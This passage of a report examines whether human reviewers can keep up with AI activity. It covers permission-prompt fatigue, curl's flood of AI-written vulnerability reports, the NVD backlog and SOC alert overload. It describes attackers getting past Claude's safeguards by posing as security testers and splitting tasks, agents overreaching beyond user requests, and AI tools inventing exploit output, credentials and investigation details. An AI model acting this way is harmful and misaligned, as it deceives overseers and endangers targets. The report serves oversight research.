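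According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained people can miss 40% or more of the targets in laboratory searches where at most one image in ten contains a target. Wolfe's group tried seven ways to reduce these misses. The only one that worked was inserting short bursts with many targets and giving feedback during them, and it also increased false alarms. Pairing searchers did not help. Neither did forcing them to respond more slowly, so haste cannot be the whole explanation. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most of the misses to wandering attention, based on an experiment in which 60 people searched for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials.

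Most of this research uses images, while an agent's reviewer reads commands or code. Someone searching a suitcase for a knife knows roughly what a knife looks like, but a harmful change to a program can take forms the reviewer has never seen, so the laboratory figures may not apply. Still, *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found a similar effect among people who label images for training AI systems, in both individual and combined group judgments. Combining judgments generally reduced errors but did not remove the effect, because rarity had biased everyone in the same direction.

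### Trust in a system that is usually right

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues tested 27 radiologists for it. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, and each mammogram came with a suggested rating that they believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

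| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. The results show how people respond to supposed AI advice, but they do not predict the error rate of any real clinic, because the AI product did not exist and 12 errors in 40 cases is a high rate.

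A permission prompt is a recommendation of a kind, since the agent has already chosen the command. The user has also usually seen the agent make many sensible requests before it makes a bad one. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that heavy use of agents also erodes the skills people need to oversee them. If so, a reviewer could get worse over months as well as over an afternoon, and rest would not reverse the longer decline.

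### Less time for each item

Reviewers may also judge worse because they have less time for each item. Some of the best evidence comes from the US patent office, where examiners have to search for earlier inventions that would make an application invalid. Michael Frakes and Melissa Wasserman studied whether examiners grant more patents when they have less time (*Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, 2017). Examiners get less time for each application after certain promotions, so Frakes and Wasserman could follow the same examiners as their time shrank.

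After such promotions, examiners searched less and granted more patents, and the extra patents were of below-average quality. Promoted examiners have more experience, but the lower quality suggests they had not simply become faster and better at recognising good applications. If they had, the extra patents should not have been worse than the rest.

Overloaded reviewers probably err towards the decision that takes less work. A patent examiner who rejects an application has to find grounds and explain them, so a shortage of time favours approval. It also favours approval when a maintainer would have to explain what is wrong with a pull request, or when a developer's agent stops working if its request is refused. Where refusal is easier, an overloaded reviewer might reject good items instead.

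### What developers do with agents' code

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who reviewed agents' code in public software projects, each of whom had reviewed at least ten pull requests from agents. It covered 11,429 reviews from the first seven months of 2025. Reviewers approved 27.9% of pull requests in the earliest tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the latest tenth. The average number of comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

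The median time from the opening of a pull request to its review also rose, from 3.9 hours in the first half of each person's reviews to 13.5 hours in the second half. Yu and colleagues think reviewers left the requests waiting longer and spent less time inspecting them.

Another explanation is that the agents improved. All four of the main agents in the data received updates during 2025, and a reviewer who approves more code because it is better is not judging worse. Yu and colleagues did not measure the code's quality, so they could not rule this out. They found that the same projects approved a smaller share of human-written pull requests over the period, so reviewers had not become more lenient towards everyone. But that result is consistent both with reviewers checking agent code less closely and with the agents writing better code. The fall in comments is also consistent with both,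 since better code needs fewer comments.

Developers' own accounts suggest that some become less careful over time, but that most still pay more attention to risky requests. Of the 107 people who answered questions about permissions in Salerno and colleagues' survey, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Yet 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. If people do save their attention for risky requests, they could approve most requests and still judge fairly well. But Anthropic's testers approved most of the clearly dangerous commands they saw, which is a reason to doubt that people do this as well as they believe.

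Agents can also make more work for a thorough reviewer. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at one large technology company. When these developers asked an agent to fix a mistake, they felt they had to review all the code again because the agent might have changed other parts of it, so one piece of work could need several full reviews. They rarely watched an agent work and mostly checked the result afterwards. To save time, some relied on the agent's plan as a guide to what it had done.

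### Failures without a heavy load

People can approve harmful actions even when they have very little to review. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests from an agent, half of them malicious. With so few requests, and so many of them malicious, neither fatigue nor rarity should have affected their judgement much. Volunteers who saw an ordinary prompt with a short description still approved 55% of the malicious requests.

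Many of the malicious requests looked harmless on their own. For example, an agent might ask to send a file to an approved recipient after filling it with data the user had said must stay private. When volunteers saw the exact details of the action, their approval of malicious requests fell to 43.3%. Adding the user's original instructions and a log of the agent's earlier steps reduced it to 32.5%. A screen that linked those steps to the pending action reduced it to 24.2%, though this last drop may have been due to chance.

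Better information took longer to read. The median decision took 16.3 seconds with the ordinary prompt and 33.2 seconds with the best screen, so a reviewer would get through about half as many requests in the same time.

Reducing the number of prompts does not guarantee better decisions either. In Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who were asked about all 18 actions allowed 40.3% of these seven. In another group, an automatic check handled eight of the harmless actions, leaving ten prompts. This group allowed 46.1% of the actions that overreached, even though these made up seven of their ten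 prompts.

A third group set its own rules in advance and then saw about 11 prompts on average. Its members approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions that reached them. The comparison is flawed because Yan added people to this group after random assignment had ended, and because the rules determined which prompts each person saw. Some of the unrequested actions were also so mild that people may have been happy to allow them. For example, most participants in every group approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight. Eighteen prompts may also be too few to tire anyone, so the experiment cannot show whether cutting 200 prompts to 100 would help.

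### A model of a tiring reviewer

If attention runs down with use, asking people to check more actions could make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explores this idea in a simulation. An automatic guard gives each of an agent's actions a risk score. It allows those below a threshold and escalates the rest, meaning that it passes them to a person. The person's reliability after ℓ reviews is

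r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)),

where r is the chance of stopping a dangerous action and C is the number of reviews that the person can do before tiring. With C = 25, the reviewer catches everything for the first 25 reviews. Reliability then falls by two percentage points with each review until it reaches 20% at the 65th, where it stays.

Under this formula, harmless actions sent for review use up the reviewer's attention before a dangerous one arrives. If a dangerous action comes 65th, after 64 harmless ones, the reviewer has a 20% chance of stopping it. If the guard allows half of the harmless actions without asking the reviewer, the dangerous one comes 33rd and the chance rises to 84%.

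But a guard that escalates too little will let dangerous actions through by itself. Turan looked for the share of escalated actions that gave the fewest misses in total:

| Reviews before tiring (C) | Best share to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
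| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In each case, escalating everything was worse than escalating about two-thirds. The simulation also suggests that a deliberate flood does less damage when the guard sends people fewer routine requests, though a large enough flood still succeeds.

These results depend heavily on the fatigue formula, which Turan assumed rather than fitted to data on people. Under that formula, a reviewer who checked 125 actions, with the dangerous ones spread evenly among them, would miss about 52% of the dangerous ones, so the formula alone accounts for most of the 57% in the table. The simulation also used a single set of 125 actions, of which Turan labelled 83 as dangerous or in need of approval. Such actions are presumably much rarer in real use, so a guard could let far more harmless actions through without asking, and the best share to escalate might be well below two-thirds.

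The formula is also based on a reviewer who makes no mistakes when fresh. Anthropic's testers stopped only about 17% of dangerous commands even early on. For people like them, halving the number of prompts could at best raise the share they stop from 5% back to 17%, which would still be poor protection.

### Has anyone measured the fatigue curve?

Turan called for a study to replace the assumed curve with one measured on people. Anthropic's experiment, published two months later, comes closest, but it gives only two points, and they come from different testers. A better test would assign people at random to short and long sessions, place several known dangerous items at random positions, and also count refusals of harmless items. Researchers could then distinguish tired reviewers from fast ones, and a reduced ability to recognise danger from a reluctance to refuse.

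One experiment did test the same people repeatedly, and they improved. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 programmers to complete six tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, one of the agent's solutions passed the automatic checks but contained a hidden defect. Participants found and fixed 27.8% of these defects in the first round and 51.4% in the second.

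Six tasks are a light load, so the improvement does not show that fatigue is unimportant. Participants most likely improved because they saw the results of their first three solutions before the second round and learned that passing the checks was not enough. Mackworth's observers also did better with feedback. Participants could not rely on their own confidence in place of feedback, because they rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five in 79% of the cases where they missed a hidden defect.

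Seeing an agent fail may make reviewers more careful only briefly. Participants caught a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when the task came straight after one in which the agent had visibly failed, but in only 1 of 11 when they had completed one correct task in between. The numbers are small, but if the pattern holds, a single success from the agent may be enough to make reviewers less careful again.

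## Has AI-generated work already exceeded what human reviewers can handle?

curl is a free program that transfers data over the internet. It runs in phones, cars, televisions and game consoles, and its founder, the Swedish developer Daniel Stenberg, puts the number of installations at around thirty billion. Because a security flaw in curl could affect so many people, its maintainers invite anyone who finds one to report it. In 2025 and 2026, people using AI sent in reports faster than the maintainers could comfortably deal with them, and Stenberg described what happened almost month by month.

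### False reports at curl

In September 2025 curl's security team had seven members and received three or four reports a week, according to Stenberg (2025), in *From suspicion to published curl CVE*. Someone usually replied within an hour. Several members then spent anything from a few hours to a few days working out whether the report was right. Most reports did not describe a real security problem, and the team closed them quickly. For the few that did, the team agreed on a severity with the reporter, wrote a fix, worked out which versions of curl had the flaw, and published an advisory with a CVE number. (CVE, short for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, is a public list that gives each known security flaw its own number.)

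Many of the reports were already AI-written and false. Brockmeier (2026), in *Open source security in spite of AI*, describes a May 2025 report of a supposed exploit in how curl handles HTTP/3, a protocol for loading web pages. It included a demonstration and output from a debugging tool, but the output was fake and the function supposedly at fault did not exist. Stenberg said he had wasted far too much time on it. He estimated that about one report in six had once described a real vulnerability, but only one in 20 or 30 did by early 2026.

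The curl team tried several remedies. It asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. It banned some reporters, but they could open new accounts. Shaming reporters in public helped a little. Curl had been paying $500 for a minor flaw and up to $10,000 for a critical one. Stenberg suspected that people were after the money, so the project stopped paying at the end of January 2026.

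Few of the senders probably meant to overload the team. Stenberg thought many of them sincerely believed that a chatbot would find a security problem if they asked it to. Those who wanted a bounty had good reason to hope that someone would read their report carefully.

### Accurate reports at curl

A few days after the bounty ended, Stenberg saw little sign that ending it had made a difference. The reports changed in March 2026, and by April they were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, with 15 to 16% describing real vulnerabilities, according to Stenberg's (2026) *High-Quality Chaos*. Almost all the reports showed signs of AI help, such as their wording and great detail. curl still paid nothing for them, so money was not the only thing that had attracted reporters. Ending the bounty may have put off careless reporters, but AI tools were also getting better at finding flaws, and it is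 not possible to tell from the timing which mattered more.

Better reports made the team's work harder. If three or four reports arrive each week and 4% are real, the team has to fix and publish a vulnerability about once every seven weeks. If one report arrives each day and 15% are real, it has to do so about once a week. That is more than seven times as many vulnerabilities from only twice as many reports.

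By late May the curl team was receiving more than one report a day, and Stenberg, who works on curl full time, was spending almost all his days on them. Stenberg (2026), in *curl up 2026 summary*, says twelve confirmed vulnerabilities were waiting for publication halfway through the release cycle, already a record for the project. The team felt it had to keep up with new reports because a growing list of possible security problems was a mental burden in itself. Stenberg's wife expressed concern about his working hours for the first time, and he was worried about his colleagues too.

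In June the curl team decided to take a break and accept no vulnerability reports from 1 July until 3 August (Stenberg, 2026, *curl summer of bliss*). Customers with paid support contracts would still get help, and the team would delay the next release by two weeks to leave time for any reports that had piled up.

Stenberg (2026) writes in *What the bliss taught us* that the maintainers felt relieved within days and went back to reviewing contributions and writing code. One person emailed a report anyway, and Stenberg ignored it. No company bought a support contract to keep its access to the team during the break, which he took as a sign that commercial users were not worried.

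Refusing vulnerability reports is riskier than refusing pull requests because an unread report can leave a real flaw in every installed copy of the program, where an attacker with the same AI tools might find it. When the break ended, Stenberg did not know whether anyone had taken advantage of it, though he thought it unlikely.

Stenberg also expected that people might have saved up their reports for August. But in *Daniel's week* for 14 August, Stenberg (2026) noted that reports were still infrequent two weeks after curl reopened. Perhaps some reporters had turned to other projects in the meantime. Stenberg was also on the security teams of other projects, and those teams had seen no real slowdown in July.

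### The October peak

The quiet had ended by 7 October, when curl had 22 vulnerabilities waiting for publication. One was of high severity, only the third such flaw since 2021, and the team had brought the next release forward because of it (Stenberg, 2026, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*). *Daniel's week* for 9 October reported a total of 24, a record for a single release cycle. In May, the total for curl's history of nearly thirty years had been 188.

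Stenberg wrote in *Daniel's week* for 24 October that reports kept arriving after the 14 October release, at about ten a day over the following weekend and for several days afterwards, and that the team had by then confirmed another thirteen vulnerabilities.

Ten reports a day is about twenty times the rate of September 2025. If each report took four person-hours to assess, seven people would each spend nearly six hours a day on assessment before fixing anything. In the slides for his talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Stenberg put the real figure at "hours to days" per report. He added that better reports take longer to handle and that fixing a confirmed problem is usually quick.

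On 20 October Stenberg announced that, from the 26th, people should report low- and medium-severity flaws in public. High and critical flaws would stay private until curl had a fix. More than 90% of recent submissions had been below high severity. Stenberg (2026) says in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that the maintainers were close to their limits and had to act to survive.

The new policy is meant to raise C in the earlier formula by letting anyone help to assess a report, write a fix or check an advisory. It doesn't change the number of reports (V) or the work each one needs (L). Stenberg had noticed that researchers fed every published fix to their AI models to look for similar mistakes, and he hoped they would now do so before a release instead of after it. Attackers can also read about a flaw before users have the corrected version, but he accepted this because the flaws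 concerned were not serious.

Pull requests were increasing too. Stenberg suspected that some contributors did not understand the changes their agents had written, because they answered questions with long AI-generated explanations. The project reduced the number of pull requests a contributor can have open at once to two, whether or not they use AI.

### A scan that curl had asked for

At the end of October, a curl maintainer signed the project up for OSS Scanner, an Anthropic service that searches important free software for security flaws. On 5 November, one automated email listed 45 claimed vulnerabilities and 23 ordinary bugs. The team reviewed the 45 claims first, and Stenberg (2026) reported the results in *curl on OSS-Scanner*.

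Five were low-severity vulnerabilities, 36 were ordinary bugs, and three were not bugs. One described the problem backwards, and its suggested patch would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

The share of confirmed vulnerabilities, 11%, was lower than curl's average for 2026, but the team had also become stricter about what counted as a vulnerability. It now classed some very unlikely problems as ordinary bugs, when it might have called them low-severity vulnerabilities earlier in the year. This saves work because an ordinary bug needs no advisory or CVE number, but it could make curl's review less thorough if the problems are more likely than the team thinks.

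Stenberg posted the 45 claims on the public tracker over several days to soften the impact on his colleagues. On 18 November, eleven of the bugs were still unfixed. curl had taken part voluntarily, and he believed other people with similar tools would have found and reported the same problems anyway. But he wrote that curl might reconsider taking part if later scans also turned up mostly trivial problems.

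### Why accurate reports can take more work than false ones

Accurate reports take reviewers more work than false ones, which they can close once they recognise them as false. Of the 45 claims in the November scan, 41 pointed to something that needed fixing. Suppose a reviewer needs one hour to dismiss a claim, four to handle an ordinary bug, and 16 to take a confirmed vulnerability from first reading to published advisory.

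| Outcome | Claims | Hours for each | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed vulnerability | 5 | 16 | 80 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 4 | 144 |
| Not a bug, or wrong | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| All claims | 45 | | 228 |

If all 45 claims had been false, the team would have needed 45 hours, about a fifth as much. These hours are invented, and the comparison depends on how quickly reviewers can recognise a false claim. If each one took five hours, as it might for a report as elaborate as the fake HTTP/3 one, 45 false claims would take 225 hours, almost exactly as much as the real scan.

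False reports also wear people down. Stenberg's slides from October describe the burnout from saying "This isn't real" many times a day. A team that gets too many false reports can stop paying for them, ban the senders or close reports sooner, but those measures do not help much against true reports.

Some of curl's supporters have told Stenberg to ignore anything AI produces. Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, replies that ignoring a real flaw because an AI found it would leave users vulnerable, and that he and some colleagues have contracts to provide customers with secure software. The team considered dismissing all low-severity reports. But the CVE programme lets reporters appeal, so if curl refused to give a real vulnerability a number, someone else would assign one.

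AI tools can keep producing such reports for a long time because programmers can combine the options in curl's library in a nearly unlimited number of ways, and AI models find strange combinations that do something unexpected. Stenberg argues that many of these combinations would never occur in real use, so publishing them protects nobody and makes work for curl's users and the team. But the reports that arrived in September and early October included the high-severity flaw, which the team would have missed if it had stopped reading them.

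Producing findings can cost far less than checking them. Stenberg's slides quote an example from Contrast Security, which sells security software. An AI scan of a business application with 1.8 million lines of code cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Sorting through them at half an hour each would take an engineer 1,780 hours, not counting any fixes. The company priced that time at $128,000, about 400 times the cost of the scan.

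Most of what is known about curl's overload comes from Stenberg, who sells curl support and wants more companies to buy it. But curl publishes its vulnerability reports after closing them, so outsiders can check much of his account. In April he asked other projects whether they saw the same trend, and people from more than 25, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, said they did. He called the poll unscientific, and it cannot show how many projects had a different experience.

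### The National Vulnerability Database

Every flaw that receives a CVE number creates work for analysts at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the National Vulnerability Database. The database copies each new CVE entry within about an hour, and the analysts then add details such as a severity score and a list of affected products, a step NIST calls enrichment. Companies use these details to decide which flaws to fix first, and many security programs read them automatically.

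For years the analysts aimed to enrich every entry. NIST (2026) reported that submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025. In 2025 the analysts enriched nearly 42,000 entries, 45% more than in any earlier year, but still fell behind. NIST stopped trying to enrich every entry on 15 April 2026.

The analysts now prioritize flaws that attackers are known to have used and flaws in software that the US government uses or classes as critical, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026). Other new entries still appear in the database, but without a date for enrichment. NIST decided to move the existing backlog, except entries published since the beginning of March, into a category called "Not Scheduled". Anyone can email a request to have a particular entry enriched.

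NIST has therefore reorganised its review and stopped reviewing many entries. It did so openly, and users can see which entries nobody has analysed. If it had instead spent less time on each entry, the published details would have been less reliable, and users would have found this harder to detect. Companies now have to analyse the flaws that NIST no longer reviews themselves or buy the information elsewhere, and many may end up analysing the same flaw separately.

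### How much of NIST's backlog comes from AI?

AI probably explains only a small part of the growth up to 2025. Submissions rose 263% in five years, an average of about 29% a year, and the first chatbots that could write a plausible vulnerability report appeared only in the second half of that period. In the first quarter of 2026, submissions were nearly a third higher than a year earlier, only slightly faster growth than the average of the previous five years. NIST did not mention AI in its statement, but Infosecurity Magazine reported that Harold Booth, a computer scientist at NIST, said new discovery tools based on language models were largely responsible for growth in the number of product names that analysts have to record.

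Poor management also did a lot of damage. The Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026) traces the backlog to February 2024, when the contract for the analysts lapsed and enrichment almost stopped. Help Net Security's *How NIST fumbled management of the National Vulnerability Database* adds that NIST had two years' notice that it needed a new contractor. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, also declined to renew its funding for the database in 2024.

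NIST hired a new contractor in May 2024 and promised to clear its backlog of about 13,000 unprocessed entries by the end of September. To meet that deadline, the analysts would have had to process about 6,200 entries a month, but they have never managed more than 5,000. NIST did not have a fully trained team until November 2024, and it also gave the analysts other jobs, such as answering emails. By the end of 2025 the backlog had passed 27,000.

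The inspector general estimated that a fully trained team working only on enrichment could have processed about 5,300 entries a month, or 63,600 a year. Infosecurity Magazine reported 48,171 new CVE entries in 2025. If the estimate is right, NIST's analysts could have kept up with new entries that year and reduced the backlog, so the number of submissions was not why they fell behind.

That spare capacity may have disappeared in 2026. The inspector general expected more than 60,000 entries for the year, and Jerry Gamblin, an engineer at Cisco, forecast 70,135. His forecast did not account for the AI models for finding vulnerabilities that Anthropic and OpenAI had just announced. If submissions keep growing at 29% a year, even a well-run team of the current size would soon fall behind.

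Some of the analysts' work was also unnecessary. Two tasks, scoring severity and listing affected products, took about 80% of their time. Yet by August 2025, nearly 80% of the organisations that submit entries supplied their own severity scores, and CISA filled in many of the missing ones. When the inspector general's staff scored flaws independently, they agreed only 12% of the time, so a second score from NIST may not have added much. NIST now skips this step for most entries that already have a score, which reduces L with little obvious harm.

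NIST had already tried to put the most urgent entries first, with limited success. The inspector general examined 226 flaws that attackers were known to be using and considered one working day a reasonable time for enrichment. NIST took longer in 34% of cases. Triage may work better now that analysts no longer have to work through everything else, but the delays on such a short list suggest that a priority rule alone is not enough.

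### Other software projects

Maintainers of free software also report longer queues of pull requests. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) describes a Linux Foundation survey of 234 contributors and maintainers. Maintainers estimated that about a quarter of the pull requests they received were low-quality or AI-generated, and close to a third in projects with more than 50 contributors.

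These estimates are hard to interpret because they put bad work and AI-generated work in the same category, although curl's experience shows that AI-generated work can be accurate. Contributors also do not always disclose that they used AI, and about one in five said they never do. The survey is better evidence of how maintainers feel about their workload. Those on large projects complained most about slow reviews, and they now worry more about burnout than about the quality of AI-assisted code.

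Large projects don't necessarily cope better, because having more contributors doesn't always mean having more reviewers. A popular project attracts many people who want to change its code, but only a few know the code well enough to approve a change.

AI also helps reviewers, though perhaps not enough to keep up. Users report that AI cuts the time needed to write code by about half and the time needed to review it by over 40%. If contributors spent as many hours writing as before, they would produce twice as many changes, and with each change taking 40% less time to review, the total reviewing work would rise by about 20%. The increase could be larger, because most maintainers also said that more people were contributing, and AI saves less time on complicated tasks.

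The survey suggests that some review is becoming less thorough as well as slower. About a quarter of maintainers had no specific check for AI-assisted code. Others relied on knowing the contributor, which saves time but is weak evidence that the contributor understood what an agent had written. Three-quarters used AI tools to help check submissions, usually by summarising a change or looking for errors in its logic.

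This flood also seems largely unintentional. GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* says that most contributors act in good faith, and that many want to help a project they like, learn, or improve their career prospects. GitHub is well placed to know because it hosts a large share of the world's free software, but it also has a commercial interest in people contributing. In the survey, six in ten developers said they check AI-generated code line by line and test it fully before submitting it.

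### Patents, papers and courts

Japan received 82,188 patent applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in November. Naito cites trade press reports that linked the jump to AI-assisted drafting. But a few very active applicants could account for a one-month jump, and nobody has shown how many of the applications AI wrote.

The jump doesn't show that patent examiners are overwhelmed either, because some of these applications may never reach an examiner. Applicants in Japan have three years from filing to request an examination, and they have to pay for it. If most of the applications are examined, the extra work will be spread over several years. An applicant may also file many applications to claim as much ground as possible, without meaning to overload the patent office.

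Scientific publishing offers better evidence that reviewers are missing things. Naito cites an analysis of papers accepted in 2025 by two leading computer science conferences, NeurIPS and USENIX Security. It found that about one paper in twenty contained at least two references that an AI had probably invented. A reader can often expose an invented reference by searching for its title, so the referees who passed these papers had probably not checked the references at all. They had not necessarily become less careful, since referees may never have checked references much. Such checks were less necessary before language models, when authors rarely cited papers that did not exist.

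Some referees have also had AI write their reviews. According to another estimate that Naito cites, 21% of the reviews submitted to ICLR 2026 were written entirely by AI. As described earlier, the number of reviews per paper had stayed near four, so the conference appeared to have enough reviewers. If the estimate is right, people wrote closer to three reviews per paper. An AI-written review may still be useful, and a person may have read the paper before asking for it, but the conference cannot tell from the number of reviews.

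Naito's argument also covers courts, but the figures for rising volume come from papers and patents. A court cannot close for a month as easily as curl can, and it cannot put off a lawful claim forever because it is low priority, so a backlog would probably first appear as longer waits.

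## Can attackers using many AI agents overwhelm security monitors and incident responders?

Unlike people who send reports or pull requests, intruders on a computer network want to go unnoticed. In a large organisation, a security operations centre (SOC) is responsible for spotting them. Programs called detectors monitor network traffic, logins and individual computers, and raise an alert when something matches a rule or looks unusual. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes three tiers of analysts. The first sorts the alerts, the second investigates the serious ones, and the third hunts for intruders and does forensic work. Once analysts confirm an intrusion, incident responders contain it, for example by disconnecting a computer, then repair the damage and fix the weakness that let the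 intruder in.

### Why most alerts are false alarms

Suppose a network produces a million events a day, ten of them malicious. A detector catches 99% of the malicious events and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the harmless ones. On average it raises 9.9 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones a day, so only about 1% of the alerts are real. The base-rate fallacy is to overlook how rare attacks are and so expect far more of a 99% detector. Ndichu and colleagues credit Axelsson with showing, some two decades ago, that the fallacy limits even very accurate detectors.

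| Change to the example | False alarms | True alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 9.9 | 1% |
| Detector catches every malicious event | 1,000 | 10 | 1% |
| Twice as much harmless traffic | 2,000 | 9.9 | 0.5% |
| Detector wrongly flags 0.01% instead of 0.1% | 100 | 9.9 | 9% |
| 1,000 malicious events instead of ten | 1,000 | 990 | 50% |

Catching every attack would hardly change the analysts' workload, while a tenfold cut in the false-alarm rate would make each alert nine times as likely to be real. Doubling the harmless traffic doubles the false alarms, even if attackers do nothing new. A company could cause this increase by running its own agents on its network.

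The last row shows what happens when an attacker sends many agents whose actions the detector can recognise. The analysts get about twice as many alerts, but half of them are now real. An analyst who opens ten alerts at random is almost certain to find a real one, compared with about a 9% chance before. A mass of agents therefore helps the attacker only if the events they cause look harmless, or if analysts have learned to ignore alerts of that kind.

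### How many alerts do analysts receive?

The most detailed field evidence is a few years old. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues, studied 115 million network alerts from between 2018 and 2022 at the SOC of the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, a research centre in Illinois. The SOC had nine members and received 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01% of the alerts studied were connected to a successful attack.

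At least 27% of the alerts came from attacks that failed. Another 49% were what researchers call benign triggers, where the detector correctly spots something that has a harmless explanation. For example, it may flag an outdated version of Java that the organisation knowingly keeps for an old system. SOC staff had already told Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, for *99% False Positives*, that most so-called false positives were of this kind. More accurate detection would not remove these alerts because the detector has made no mistake, so someone who knows how the organisation works has to recognise them as harmless.

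Nine people could not have read all these alerts. If each spent six hours a day reading and took one minute per alert, the team would get through 3,240 alerts a day, or about 13% of the total on a quiet day and 2% on a busy one. By the earlier V × L ≤ C test, a SOC that tried to examine every alert by hand would always be saturated. In practice, rules and filters handle most alerts. From 2020 this SOC also had a router that automatically blocked the addresses behind some of them.

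The share of alerts that goes unexamined across the industry is harder to establish. Ndichu and colleagues define an "uninvestigated rate", the share of alerts on which nobody makes a decision, but the evidence they cite for growing backlogs comes from industry reports. Companies that sell security tools write many such reports and have a reason to make the problem look large.

Even the number of alerts is uncertain. *From Hype to ROI* (2026) finds no standard benchmark, with reported volumes ranging from a few hundred a day to well over ten thousand. It puts the median organisation at roughly 100 a day and the largest at nearly 1,000. Much of the disagreement probably comes from whether people count alerts before or after filtering.

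Li, Shen and colleagues (2026) worked with the security operations centre of a large internet company. *SherAgent*, their paper, gives two different figures for the alerts left for people each day after filtering, one in the thousands and the other in the hundreds. An analyst needs 10 to 20 minutes for each serious alert. At 15 minutes each, 300 alerts a day would occupy about 13 analysts for six hours, and 3,000 would occupy 125.

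Analysts under this pressure take shortcuts. Ndichu and colleagues describe skimming alerts by severity score and using blanket rules to suppress whole categories. Both shortcuts leave gaps that a skilled attacker can use. Noise can also hide a quieter intrusion. Before the data breach at the American retailer Target, security tools raised alerts that the SOC failed to act on, according to Yang and colleagues. *Predicting Tail-Risk Escalation in IDS Alert Time Series* (2026) attributes the most serious failures to sudden surges in alerts rather than to the normal daily rate. The earlier queue model would predict the same.

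AI can take over part of the work. Li and colleagues' AI investigator, also called SherAgent, traces an alert back to the start of the attack in under four minutes for less than $0.10. It has handled 53,849 alerts in live use, and its success rate was above 96% in spot checks of 980 cases. The company's previous AI tool had a high self-reported success rate, but a manual audit found that only 64.7% of its investigations were right. The tool had made up plausible details to fill gaps, so many alerts that seemed resolved had wrong answers.

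*SIR-Bench* (2026) tested an AI agent on 794 alerts, about 60% of which were real incidents. The agent recognised 97.1% of the real ones and dismissed 73.4% of the false ones. If it did as well on the 1,010 alerts in the first example, analysts would have about 276 left to review, ten of them real. That would save them nearly three-quarters of their time, but they would still spend most of the rest on false alarms.

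### Intrusions run largely by AI agents

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the operators used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. They broke into a handful. Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work and, at its peak, made thousands of requests, with several operations per second.

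The human operators made the important decisions, such as when to move from scouting a network to attacking it and which data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. At two hours of work for every five minutes of review, one person could supervise 24 such tasks at once. But the attackers also had to check Claude's claims, because it often overstated what it had found and sometimes invented login details that did not work.

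The volume of activity did not protect the attackers. They hid the campaign for a while by telling Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences, and by splitting the attack into small tasks that each looked legitimate, but the sustained activity eventually triggered detection by Anthropic. Over the next ten days, Anthropic traced the extent of the operation, banned accounts as it identified them and notified the organisations affected. Anthropic does not describe what the targets' own SOCs saw, and the campaign may not have been conspicuous to them.

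Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One group, whose behaviour matched that of Russian state spies, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. It tried to reduce alerts rather than overwhelm defenders with them, using agents to monitor whether security products recognised its malicious software and to rebuild the software when they did. New detection rules used to slow such groups down, but Anthropic warns that defenders may lose that advantage.

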